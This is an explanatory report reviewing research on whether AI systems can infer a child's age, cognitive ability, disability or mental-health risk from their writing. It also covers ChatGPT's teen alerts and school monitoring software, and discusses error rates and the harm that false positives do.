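The simpler method was to prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with the dialogue and an explanation of the task. It scored an F1 of 0.86 for minors.

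The researchers then built a more structured procedure around the same model. It first identifies whom each cue describes, since "exams next week" might refer to the writer, the writer's son or the writer's own youth. Direct evidence must be a short quotation or near-quotation that a checker could find in the dialogue. Strong cues, such as a school assignment or a settled adult responsibility, take priority over weak ones. Low mood or a family argument counts only when several such cues agree and nothing stronger contradicts them. The procedure also retrieves up to three similar training dialogues to check for consistency, but they can't override what the current writer said. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, proposed changes to the instructions, and the researchers' program kept those that improved results on separate dialogues without breaking anything that had worked.

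This raised F1 to 0.92. Precision rose from 0.83 to 0.94 and recall from 0.88 to 0.90, so most of the gain came from mistaking fewer adults for minors. When the researchers removed the retrieved cases and other context, recall went up a little but precision fell to 0.87. Without anything to compare them with, the model evidently mistakes many adults who use school words or describe family troubles for minors.

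The Chinese system had no "uncertain" option and classified a writer as an adult when it found too little evidence, whereas OpenAI's policy is to treat users as minors when their age is in doubt. Using the Chinese system with OpenAI's default would identify more children but wrongly flag more adults, and the published scores would no longer apply.

Fifty adults aged 20 to 30 read 40 of the test dialogues and classified 72.6% correctly on average. The system did slightly worse on average on the same dialogues, scoring 60%, 77.5% and 65% in its three runs. Always answering "minor" would have scored 55%. The researchers had weighted the 40 dialogues towards difficult ones, so the readers' score can't be compared directly with the system's score on the full test set, which was about 20 points higher. The readers' majority vote was much more accurate than the average reader, and was right on 87%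 of the 38 dialogues that didn't end in a tie.

### Deciding whether to guess at all

A tutor usually has no reason to estimate the age of a pupil who asks for help with fractions. Zhang and colleagues therefore separate the decision to guess, which they call the trigger, from the guess itself.

Under their rule, the system should infer age only when the request concerns how old the current writer or another named participant seems, their stage of schooling, or risks related to their being a minor. A conversation about schools or a passing mention of someone else's child doesn't qualify. A single school-related word, emotional remark or reference to family isn't enough to infer age, but several weak signs that agree may be.

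Suppose a child writes about doing homework in a café while their mother works nights. Under the rule, the model may estimate the writer's age if the platform asks whether the conversation shows a child at risk, but it has no reason to if the platform asks it to correct the spelling. The text is the same in both cases, so the justification depends on the purpose.

The researchers tested the trigger on 480 requests, half of which justified an age inference. They used 288 to develop the wording of the rule and kept 192 for the final test. Their first wording caught 72% of the requests that justified an inference, and the revised one caught 86%. Precision stayed at about 82%, so more than one in six of the inferences the system triggered were unwarranted. Precision was this high partly because half of the requests justified an inference. In a tutoring app, where nearly every message is about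 schoolwork, unwarranted inferences would make up a much larger share.

Missed triggers also reduce the number of children the system protects, because it then never checks whether the writer is a minor. If their errors were independent, a trigger with 86% recall followed by a detector with 90% recall would find about 78% of the minors they should. The paper doesn't test the two steps together.

A model has to notice signs of youth before it can decide whether several weak ones justify guessing the writer's age. Even if it decides they don't, it may already have inferred an age internally. A rule restricting age guesses is still useful because it can stop the platform from asking for that inference, recording it or acting on it.

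### A seventeen-year-old who writes formally

Zhang and colleagues' invented minors reveal that they are minors mostly through their circumstances, such as school timetables, exams and parents' rules. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested what models do when the text contains hardly any such clues.

The study, also from October 2026, used three handwritten answers to an extra-credit question on a community-college biology exam: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The 17-year-old gave the most formal answer, writing that happiness "has numerous interpretations depending on the person", and was unsure whether he was happy. The 28-year-old listed a roof, a full belly, a car and a phone, and the 45-year-old wanted hockey season tickets.

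Lee gave six models all three answers, along with the writers' ages and genders, and asked them to match each answer to its writer. In a separate test, the models had to estimate the ages without options. An estimate for the 17-year-old counted as correct if it was within three years or if the model gave a range that included 17.

| Model | Trials that gave the 17-year-old's answer to an adult | Free estimates of the 17-year-old's age that were correct | Average confidence when matching all three |
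|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81% | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 0% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% | 0% | 88% |

Three of the models did worse than random matching, which would attribute the teenager's answer to an adult two-thirds of the time. They usually attributed it to the 28-year-old. Lee attributes this to the models treating a formal, hedged style as a sign of maturity. Teenagers have good reason to write formally for a teacher, and an AI tutor would see a lot of such writing.

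The free estimates are closer to what a platform would need, since a platform has no list of three possible ages to choose from. Claude Fable 5, which almost always matched the teenager correctly, got only about a quarter of the free estimates right. Much of its success in matching must have come from comparing the answers and ruling out the alternatives. Grok, GPT-4o and DeepSeek got none of the free estimates right, even though a guess of 20 would have counted as correct.

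Small changes to the prompt affected some models' accuracy. When Lee added a sentence telling the models to consider that writers may adapt to their audience, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy across the three answers rose from 63% to 84%, but the three weakest models did not detectably improve. Claude Fable 5, the best model, fell from 94% to 69% when Lee correctly introduced the answers as coming from a community-college biology final. Calling them a written survey made no difference. The study didn't establish why the true description lowered accuracy.

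A platform could not safely rely on only the models' confident guesses. Confidence was positively correlated with correctness only for Claude Fable 5, and the correlation was weak, at 0.12. For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so sending their least confident answers to a human reviewer would select the answers more likely to be right. Confidence was a better guide to correctness for the human readers in the Chinese study, who were right 55% of the time at the lowest level of confidence and 79% at the highest.

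The study uses only three English texts on one subject, and it includes a teenager whose style doesn't fit the stereotype. It shows that models can make this mistake badly and repeatedly, but not how often they make it with teenagers in general. Lee didn't ask people to do the matching, so it's unknown whether a teacher would have done better. The paper also printed the writers' answers in full while Lee was still seeking their written consent. Lee had the idea for the study after the class, and the signed originals are lost.

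Models may also overestimate younger children's ages when they have only the words. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o each classed more than half of 8- to 11-year-olds as over 13 from transcripts of their speech. From the audio, they classed 11.6% and 2.5% as over 13, respectively. Although the transcripts record speech rather than writing, they came from real children.

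### From a test set to a population

Minors made up half of Zhang and colleagues' test set, which flatters the system's precision. Few general-purpose chatbots will have users split so evenly.

Suppose a service has 10,000 users, 1,000 of them minors. With a recall of 0.904, the system would flag 904 minors and miss 96. The published precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 6.2% of the adults in the test. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 557 of the service's 9,000 adults. Of the 1,461 users flagged, 904 would be minors, so precision would fall from 94% to about 62%.

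Other populations give very different answers:

| Share of users who are minors | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Precision | Minors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 613 | 13% | 10 |
| 10% | 904 | 557 | 62% | 96 |
| 50% | 4,522 | 310 | 94% | 478 |
| 95% | 8,592 | 31 | over 99% | 908 |

The bottom row resembles a tutoring service for schools. Almost every user flagged as a child there is one, but about two-thirds of the 1,377 users the system would class as adults would also be children. A service like that would do better to assume that everyone is a child and ask the teachers to identify themselves.

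Direct prompting had an F1 only six points lower than the structured procedure's, but it flagged about 18% of the adults in the test as minors. If 10% of writers were minors, its precision would be about 35%, so nearly two-thirds of the writers it flagged would be adults.

All of this assumes that error rates from synthetic Chinese dialogues also apply to real users, and they may not. The researchers chose adults who were easy to mistake for minors, so the false-positive rate among ordinary adults could be lower. Real minors could also be harder to recognise than the synthetic ones generated from a textbook, and that would reduce recall.

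Repeated checks, however, raise an adult's risk of being misclassified as a child. ChatGPT's age predictions can change over time, so an adult who passes one check may fail a later one. If a system with a false-positive rate of 6.2% checked every adult once a month, and each month's errors were independent, it would flag more than half of them at least once in a year. Errors about the same person are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the error rate of a single test still understates the risk to someone who uses the service for years.

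The 12% figure for ChatGPT isn't enough to work out how many of the users it flags as minors really are minors. If 12% is the share of minors the system misses, its recall is about 88%, close to that of the Chinese system. If 10% of users were minors, about 91% of flagged users would then be minors at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only about 49% at a rate of 10%. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth unless OpenAI publishes the false-positive rate and the share of its users who are minors.

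## Inferring disability and cognitive ability

Most of the evidence on age came from dialogues that models had made up. The evidence on cognitive ability is better because it includes more than 10,000 essays by real children. The children belonged to the National Child Development Study, which has followed people born in Britain in one week of March 1958. In 1969, when they were eleven, they had half an hour to imagine that they were 25 and write about their work, home life and interests.

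Pongiglione, Kern and colleagues (2020) report in *Do children's expectations about future physical activity predict their physical activity in adulthood?* that they could transcribe 10,567 of the 13,669 essays that survived on microfiche. They kept the spelling mistakes and replaced names and other identifying details with placeholders. A language model reading the transcripts therefore gets the child's words without the handwriting, roughly as a tutor does from a typed message.

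### Predicting ability from 250 words

*Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) used these essays, most of them roughly 250 words long, to predict the children's test scores, their behaviour and how far they went in education.

Wolfram first turned each essay into numbers. An OpenAI model, text-embedding-ada-002, converted the essay into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the words in their context. Wolfram added 534 measures of vocabulary and sentiment, 31 measures of readability, and the rates of grammatical and typographical errors. For each trait, a filter discarded the numbers that didn't help predict it. Several standard prediction methods then learned how the remaining numbers related to the known scores, and a program called SuperLearner combined their predictions into one. Wolfram ran the procedure ten times, each time holding back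 a different tenth of the children to test the predictions on.

The results are shares of variance explained, or R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) ÷ (sum of squared errors from giving every child the average)

A value of 0 means that predicting from the essay was no better than guessing the average, and 1 means perfect prediction. Wolfram made the same predictions from teachers' assessments and from genetic scores, which add up the small effects of many DNA variants.

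| Trait | Essay | Teacher | Genetic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, age 11 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Reading, age 16 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics, age 11 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Mathematics, age 16 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Verbal ability, age 11 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Non-verbal ability, age 11 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| General cognitive ability, age 11 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Highest education by age 33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
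| Occupational aspiration | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Motivation at school | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Externalising behaviour, such as aggression | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Internalising behaviour, such as withdrawal | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The teachers had rated each child's general knowledge, number work, use of books and oral ability, along with aspects of behaviour and coordination. Remarkably, half an hour of writing predicted most of the ability test scores almost as well as these ratings did. The ratings were better at predicting later mathematics and much better at predicting behaviour, which teachers could watch and the essays hardly show. The three sources together explained 70% of the variance in general ability, close to the consistency of a good intelligence test given twice. They also explained 38% of the variance in education by age 33, compared with 12% for the parents' education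 alone.

Outperforming the genetic scores is only a modest achievement, because they predict cognitive ability weakly. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, followed 10,000 white British children and found that newer scores explained 12% of the variance in cognitive ability by early adulthood, and less in childhood.

The embeddings alone predicted almost as well as the full set of measures, which often did five to ten times better than the length of the essay. The variety of a child's vocabulary, a simpler measure, was also useful in nearly every model. But Wolfram could not establish what information in the embeddings made them predictive. It could be spelling, sentence structure, or the kind of life the child imagined, and a child's plans for the age of 25 may depend a good deal on the family.

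Wolfram's system learned from thousands of essays with test scores attached, all written on one topic by children of the same age. An AI tutor working with a new child has no such data, though a company that held both pupils' writing and their test results could build a similar system. The company would have to build a new one, because a system fitted to the schoolchildren of 1969 may not work on today's.

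### What 57% means for one child

An R² of 0.57 means that the typical error is about a third smaller than it would be if every child were predicted to be average, not that the prediction is right for 57% of children. Suppose general ability is on a scale like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Guessing 100 for every child would give a typical error of 15 points. Using the essay reduces this to 15 × √(1 − 0.57), or about 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the prediction is more than 10 points out for nearly a third of the children and more than 19 points out for about one in twenty. For education by age 33, using the essay reduces the typical error by only 14%.

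The errors matter most when someone applies a cutoff to the predictions. Suppose a platform with 1,000 pupils flags the 100 with the lowest predicted ability. On the same bell-curve assumption, about 52 of them would be among the 100 lowest scorers. The platform would wrongly flag the other 48 and miss 48 of the lowest scorers.

A researcher comparing the average ability of two large groups can tolerate errors in individual predictions, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out. When the model makes a single prediction about one child, there are no other predictions to offset its error.

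### Predictions that worked and predictions that failed

Wibaek, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Epidemiological Research via Automated Machine Learning*, used the same essays to predict three very different outcomes. For each, they used an automated service to train 15 existing language models further on the essays, then tested the best one on the roughly 15% of children they had set aside.

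Predictions of reading comprehension at age eleven worked well, with a typical error of 3.89 points on a 35-point test, compared with 6.07 from predicting the average score for every child. They explained about 59% of the variance, the same as Wolfram found with a different method. A conventional statistical model that used family background and the child's habits had a typical error of 5.41 points, or 4.14 when it also used the child's general ability score.

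The essays barely helped to predict body mass index at 33. Predictions from them had a typical error of 4.38, compared with 4.45 from assuming the average for everyone and 3.85 from a conventional model whose inputs included childhood weight and the parents' weight. Predictions of physical activity at 33 were nearly as poor, even though the essay question asked about interests and 42% of boys and 34% of girls mentioned physical activity. Given one active and one inactive adult, the model would have picked out the active one 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

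Wibaek and colleagues suggest that inference was more successful when the writing task related more directly to the outcome. An essay is a sample of a child's literacy, so it is strong evidence of reading ability. By that reasoning, a condition that affects written language should be easier to infer than one that affects attention or movement.

### What the disability studies gave their systems to read

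A child can have a low reading score without having a disability. Researchers have built many systems to detect particular conditions in children, with reported accuracies above 95% in some cases, but few of these systems use data that a text-based tutor would receive.

Several studies use handwriting. *Towards Accessible Learning* (Vydeki, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) looked for dysgraphia, a disorder that affects writing, in images of three passages that Malaysian schoolchildren had copied out, so the images showed letter shapes, spacing and alignment but none of the children's own wording. The researchers split the data by image, not by child, so the system may have trained on other samples from the children it was tested on. *Dysgraphia detection through machine learning* recorded handwriting on a tablet, and among the best cues were pen pressure and pen lifts, which a keyboard doesn't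 record.

*Explainable AI in Handwriting Detection for Dyslexia Using Transfer Learning* (Robaa, Balat and colleagues, 2024) reports the most striking figure in this group, 99.65% accuracy in sorting pictures of single letters into normal, reversed and corrected. The study did not test whether the system could distinguish dyslexic children from other children.

Speech transcripts are closer to typed text. *Pipeline para la detección del Trastorno Específico del Lenguaje (SLI)* (Arena and Quintero-Rincón, 2024) used transcripts of children telling stories to detect developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with learning and using language that older studies call specific language impairment. Useful cues included answer length and language complexity. The paper gives the number of transcripts as both 1,063 and 1,163, and the groups it lists add up to 1,265, so its result should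 be treated with some caution. Based on those groups, labelling every child as typical would have been right about 73% of the time. For autism, the review *How Technology Advances Research and Practice in Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes two studies that applied BERT, an early Google language model, to children's speech in clinical interviews and in storytelling. Children telling a story to a clinician produce far more language than a child typing a short message such as "is it 3/4".

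Games can set the tasks most likely to expose a difficulty. *Predicting risk of dyslexia with an online gamified test* (2019) did this for dyslexia, a disorder of reading and spelling. More than 200,000 people have since used a screening tool developed from it. *A Machine Learning Approach for Dyslexia Screening in a Minoritized Language Context* (2026) takes a similar approach in Catalan.

| What the system read | Condition | Participants | Reported result |
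|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting images (Vydeki and colleagues) | Dysgraphia | 83 children, 249 images | 91.8% accuracy |
| Pen movements (*Dysgraphia detection through machine learning*) | Dysgraphia | Children of various ages | 79.5% accuracy |
| Story transcripts (Arena and Quintero-Rincón) | Developmental language disorder | Over 1,000, aged 4–16 | 97.1%, apparently accuracy |
| Clinical interviews (*How Technology Advances Research and Practice in Autism Spectrum Disorder*) | Autism | 76, aged 7–16 | Over 85% accuracy |
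| Storytelling (same review) | Autism | 120, aged 4–11 | 96% accuracy |
| Game on a computer (*Predicting risk of dyslexia with an online gamified test*) | Dyslexia | Over 3,600 | Recall over 80% |
| Game on a tablet (same paper) | Dyslexia | Over 1,300 | Recall over 72% from age 9 |

Many results of this kind look better than they should because of the mix of participants. *Dyslexia, the Amsterdam Way*, which classified readers from recordings of brain activity, acknowledges this problem. Its sample had two dyslexic readers for every typical one, although only about 4% of people have dyslexia, and it excluded everyone whose reading was somewhat below average. Schools have many such readers and few dyslexic pupils, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of the pupils flagged there, as they did with age.

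The table does not include ADHD. The nearest work on writing is *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students* (Buzick, Oliveri and colleagues, 2016), which compares human and automated marks on essays by college students with and without learning disabilities or ADHD. But it studies whether the marking was fair, and the writers were adults.

### Typed text

Very little research covers the typed writing a tutor receives from pupils. *Growth Curves and Predictors of Touch-Typing Fluency in 12–13-Year-Old Students* compares pupils with and without dyslexia, but its subject is how fluently they type. It cites a review that found only eight studies of typing by schoolchildren with developmental disorders between 2008 and 2024. Two of them included pupils with dyslexia or other reading difficulties.

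Typing doesn't seem to hide a spelling difficulty. In *Does writing on a keyboard help students*, eleven pupils aged 10 to 14 with a disorder of written language wrote one story by hand and typed another, and their spelling accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. With so few pupils, only a large difference would have been detectable. *Comparing the effects of typing and handwriting on spelling performance in school* involved 305 pupils in grades 4 to 7 and also found no significant difference in spelling when pupils wrote stories, although the younger pupils copied text more accurately by hand. A spellchecker could still remove many of the errors before the tutor received the text.

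A platform can also record how someone types a message. *Does the typing task matter* logged the keystrokes of 35 university students with learning disorders and 30 without. Those with a disorder typed more slowly, made more mistakes and more often substituted one letter for another. A language model that receives only the finished message doesn't receive typing speed, but the company that runs the chat window could measure it.

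No published study appears to have tested whether a current language model can detect dyslexia, developmental language disorder, ADHD or autism from what a child types to a tutor. In the closest study, Kwako and Ormerod's work on American pupils' essays, the internal activity of a 2019 model only weakly predicted disability status. A current model could plausibly do better, at least for dyslexia, given how well the 1969 essays predicted reading.

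### Why the same errors have several causes

Dyslexia leaves traces in spelling. In *The Enduring Challenge of Literacy Issues in Adulthood*, Italian university students with and without dyslexia wrote from dictation. Those with dyslexia made more misspellings that still sounded right, and more often joined two words or split one. English equivalents would be "insted" and "alot". They did not make significantly more errors that changed the sound of a word.

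A child who types "insted" may have dyslexia, but many children who are still learning to spell make similar mistakes. *Analysis of spelling errors from the 'dyslexic sight words' list* (Cidrim, Batista and colleagues, 2024) linked many of the errors made by a dyslexic group of Brazilian schoolchildren to irregular spellings and complicated syllables. Syllables with more than one consonant and one vowel are often hard for all children at an early stage of writing. Children with dyslexia continue to have difficulty when age and good teaching should have overcome it, but a short message doesn't show how old a child is or how well they have been taught. A model that mistook a seven-year-old for a ten-year-old could therefore infer dyslexia from spelling errors that are normal at seven.

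Children writing in a second language raise a similar problem. *Language skills of adults with dyslexia in English as a foreign language* compared 18 adults with dyslexia and 18 without. Spelling errors made up 8.5% of the dyslexic group's writing and 2.6% of the other group's. Grammatical errors made up 8.9% and 6.8%, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of that size. Among people learning English, a form like "drawed" would therefore be weak evidence of dyslexia. Spelling errors are stronger evidence, but a beginner may make as many as a dyslexic writer who has studied English for years, and a model would need to distinguish between the two.

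Developmental language disorder is even harder to distinguish from language learning, because both can produce short, simple sentences with grammatical errors. Researchers address this with tasks that depend less on vocabulary. Arena and Quintero-Rincón cite a study in which 230 children, some of them bilingual in Hebrew and Russian, repeated digits, nonsense words and sentences. The tasks correctly identified 80% of the children with the disorder and 97% of those without it. A tutor teaching fractions has no reason to use such tasks.

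### Screening and guessing

Those tasks belong to screening, which a family asks for or agrees to. UNESCO (2025) examined how eleven countries identify dyslexia and found that the process often begins when a teacher notices a difficulty and recommends a formal assessment to the parents. The child then takes tests designed to detect dyslexia, such as reading made-up words aloud, and someone who understands them interprets the scores. There is a good case for making this faster and cheaper. The University at Buffalo (2025) is developing handwriting analysis to bring early screening for dyslexia and dysgraphia to areas that lack it.

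When an AI tutor guesses from a child's homework that the child has a disability, nobody has asked it to, and no one has measured how often such guesses are wrong. Parents can't dispute a guess they never hear about. The tutor can help with the child's spelling, or tell a teacher that the child finds spelling hard, without deciding that the child has a particular condition.

An AI tutor's guess that a child has a disability could still change how it teaches. The Hechinger Report describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly submitted the same pupil essays to several AI models, changing only the description of the writer, and the feedback changed too. In examples that Education Week (2026) printed, a writer with no description was advised to add evidence for a claim, while one described as having learning disabilities was praised for a "great start" and advised to split a sentence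 in two. That is poor advice for a child whose main problem is a lack of evidence. The researchers supplied the labels, however, so the experiment doesn't show how often an AI tutor would infer one on its own.

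## Inferring mental state

The child who wrote "I dint sleep much" might be worried, depressed or in danger, or might have stayed up drawing. Worry, depression and danger are different things to infer, though researchers and companies often group them under "distress" or "mental health". A passing emotion such as worry lasts minutes or hours, whereas a condition such as depression lasts weeks or years. Imminent danger means a child may attempt suicide or come to other serious harm within days.

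| Target | What would show whether a guess was right | What a tutor might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| A passing emotion | The child's own account of how they feel | Change its tone or suggest a break |
| A lasting condition | A clinical assessment | Suggest that an adult arrange an assessment |
| Imminent danger | What happens over the next few days | Give details of crisis help and alert an adult immediately |

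Brief unhappiness, depression and immediate danger are different states, and a system that reliably detects one may be useless for detecting the others. A child can be miserable for a day without being depressed, and can have depression for years without being in immediate danger.

### Moods and lasting conditions

*Using Natural Language Processing to Track Negative Emotions in the Daily Lives* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text can track an adolescent's mood. Over several weeks or months, 97 young people aged 12 to 18 answered surveys on their phones, usually two to four times a day. Each survey asked how sad, nervous and angry they felt, and asked them to write briefly about what they had been thinking and about the best and worst moments since the previous survey. GPT-4 rated the same three emotions from the written answers. The researchers also tried dictionaries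 that sort words by meaning and a program that groups words into topics.

When everyone's answers were pooled, the combined methods explained 11% to 38% of the variance in negative emotions. Within one person's answers, they explained only 6% to 11% on average. GPT-4's ratings alone explained about 10% of this within-person variance for sadness and for negative emotion overall. The pooled figures are probably higher because they include differences between people. A model can score well on pooled answers by detecting which teenagers are usually unhappier than others, even if it can't detect when a given teenager feels better or worse.

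The text explained none of the changes in overall negative emotion for some teenagers and up to 41% for others. One participant tended to feel worse when writing about family, another when writing about the past. Separate models for each participant made smaller errors, but building one requires dozens of mood ratings from that person, and a tutor that had already collected those ratings would have little need to infer the child's mood from writing. The surveys also asked directly about the most stressful moment since the last survey, so the answers contained far more emotion than a message about fractions would.

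There is less evidence on lasting conditions. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognise mental health conditions that affect about 20% of young people. All four companies have released newer models since. Part of the difficulty may be that writing about other subjects contains little information about a child's mental health. The 1969 essays, for example, predicted reading scores well but barely predicted withdrawn behaviour.

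### Suicide-related text on teenagers' phones

The largest of these studies of young people's own typing, *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026), looked for text about suicide. An app recorded what participants typed anywhere on their phones, collecting more than six million entries, such as messages and web searches. The participants were 13- to 18-year-olds at raised risk of suicide, in groups of 208 and 257. They had agreed to the recording, and parents had given permission for those under 18.

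The researchers started from word lists that others had made for crisis text lines and online therapy, then added young people's slang for suicide, some of which exists to get past social media moderation. They also had to keep the list from flagging innocent words such as "good", which contains "OD", an abbreviation for overdose.

To test the list, trained staff labelled 171,468 entries from 22 participants. Only 749 entries (0.44%) were related to suicide. The researchers also gave the entries to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with instructions and eight labelled examples (few-shot prompting). It was the only language model tested as a detector, although the paper's abstract refers to language models in the plural.

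| Task | System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find any text about suicide | Youth word list | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Find any text about suicide | GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Pick out the writer's own serious, current suicidal thoughts or behaviour from text the list had flagged | GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The two systems found the same share of the relevant entries, but the word list raised about 490 false alarms and GPT-4o mini about 1,150. The list had an advantage, because the researchers had refined it on 12,000 other entries from one of the same two groups, while the model saw eight examples. The comparison is also weak evidence of what a leading model of late 2026 could do.

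A third group, 30 children and adolescents aged 8 to 16, was closer in age to the pupils an AI tutor might teach. Only 34 of their 54,221 entries concerned suicide. The word list's F1 fell to 0.40, mainly because relevant entries were much rarer. The researchers did not test GPT-4o mini on this group.

People often write about suicide without being suicidal. In the first high-risk group, the list flagged 8,247 entries, and staff who read them all found that 4,399 were about suicide. Of those, an estimated 14.5% seriously expressed the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms", where "kms" means "kill myself". Others were about friends, films or past episodes. About 8% of all flagged entries were therefore both serious and current. Staff counted an entry as serious if they did not read it as a joke, and nobody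 assessed how much danger the writer was in.

GPT-4o mini had trouble telling jokes from serious entries, even when the researchers supplied other messages typed around the same time. Its judgements were more useful for comparing groups. With the word list alone, the odds that an entry would be flagged were about a third higher for young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour than for those without one. After GPT-4o mini filtered the flagged entries, the odds for the first group were more than twice those for the second. A school deciding whether to phone a parent, however, is acting on one message or a handful, and the filter is often wrong about single messages.

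The absence of such text does not rule out a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour either. In the first group, 68 of the 99 participants with such a history never typed anything about their own suicidal behaviour. The other 31 did, as did 1 of the 41 participants without a history.

Published scores for detecting suicidal thoughts are often much higher than these. *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation* (Gil Arias, Blandón Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies. Several reported F1 scores of 93% to 97%. Most of the 25 used social media posts, mainly from Reddit and X. Posts in a forum about suicide are more explicit than private messages, and a far larger share of them is relevant. One of the reviewed methods scored 97% on one collection of texts and 75% on another.

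### The days before a hospital admission

Detecting text about suicide differs from detecting imminent danger. *In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) examined five adolescents from the first high-risk group who were admitted to hospital in a suicidal crisis during the study. They had typed an average of about 21,000 entries each. The study compared each person's writing in the ten days before admission with their usual writing, using the same word list and a small language model that labelled messages as negative or not.

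In four of the five cases, suicide-related and negative messages became more frequent in those ten days. Suicide-related messages rose most in the last five days, and one participant typed them at 11 times their usual rate on the day before admission. But similar rises appeared in the preceding weeks, when no admission followed. The researchers judged the changes by eye from graphs. They also chose the cases because a crisis had occurred, so the study can't show how often the same pattern appears in teenagers who are never admitted.

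Two clinicians read the same messages and noticed conflicts with family and friends that the software largely missed. The software treated each message separately, so it could not connect "I went to school" with a later message, "I hated it". It also missed a friend's suicidal crisis that one participant wrote about without using any word on the list. A current language model could read a whole conversation at once and might avoid some of these errors, but the researchers did not test one.

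Even the successful attempts depended on knowing how each person normally wrote across every app on their phone. An AI tutor has only what a child types to it. If that is mostly homework, there may be no comparable record of the child's usual writing to compare with their writing during a bad week.

### ChatGPT's alerts to parents

OpenAI already acts on inferences about danger. According to its help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, when a teenager has linked their account to a parent's, software looks for prompts that suggest serious self-harm, and trained reviewers then decide whether there are signs of acute distress. If there are, OpenAI alerts the parent, who cannot read the conversation. When it introduced the alerts, OpenAI accepted that some would be false and said it would rather alert a parent than stay silent, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental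 Health Notifications* (2025).

In tests for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the alerts often did not arrive. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's. Testers played four invented teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. No alert arrived for any of the four, although they were explicit from the first few exchanges.

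In its wider tests, the institute received four alerts. Two came on an account that had sent 990 prompts over several weeks, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. The other two came on a second account, within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. The institute concluded that alerts depend on accumulated history and not on how serious a message is. That is plausible, but those accounts had sent hundreds more prompts, which gave the system many more chances to flag one.

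OpenAI disputes the results, saying that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI specified and others for longer. Fowler, writing for the testing team, reports failures well after three hours. The institute didn't publish how many accounts were in each group, so the size of the problem is uncertain. It also acknowledges in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that makers of some of the products it tests help fund it.

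The testers disclosed suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so the system had little to infer except how urgent the danger was. If it can miss that urgency, it is unlikely to do better with a child who only hints at self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

ChatGPT's replies were better than its alerts, but uneven. Psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that called for professional or crisis help. After OpenAI launched the teen version in August 2026, ChatGPT suggested at least one of these in 74% of its replies to those prompts, slightly down from 77% before the launch. It named a crisis hotline in 23%, down from 33%, but encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult in 94%, up from 87%. It also offered crisis or professional help in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that the psychiatrists thought needed neither. OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger data showed an increase in hotline information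 for under-18s over the period.

### School monitoring software

Some American schools use software that scans what pupils write on school systems and alerts staff to signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. One such product, Gaggle, raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, according to an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025). More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

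In one year, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in a Vancouver, Washington school district, about 10% of those enrolled. At the district's arts school, the figure was about one in four. The Associated Press' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* describes a pupil there who had to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. Pupils at an arts school presumably write more fiction than most, and fiction often describes events that would be alarming if they were real.

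The software also looks for threats and nudity, so these figures don't give an error rate for detecting suicide risk. They also can't show how many pupils in danger the software missed. Finding that out would require following up the pupils it never flagged.

A false alarm can have much worse consequences for a child than an awkward meeting. The Morning Sun's *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students* (2025) reports that police arrested a 13-year-old girl after software flagged an offensive joke she had made to classmates online. Monitoring has also revealed pupils' sexuality against their wishes, according to a Center for Democracy & Technology report cited in the Knight Institute's *School surveillance systems threaten student privacy*. This can happen even when the software correctly flags a private message, because the message may then be shown to an adult the child would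 never have told.

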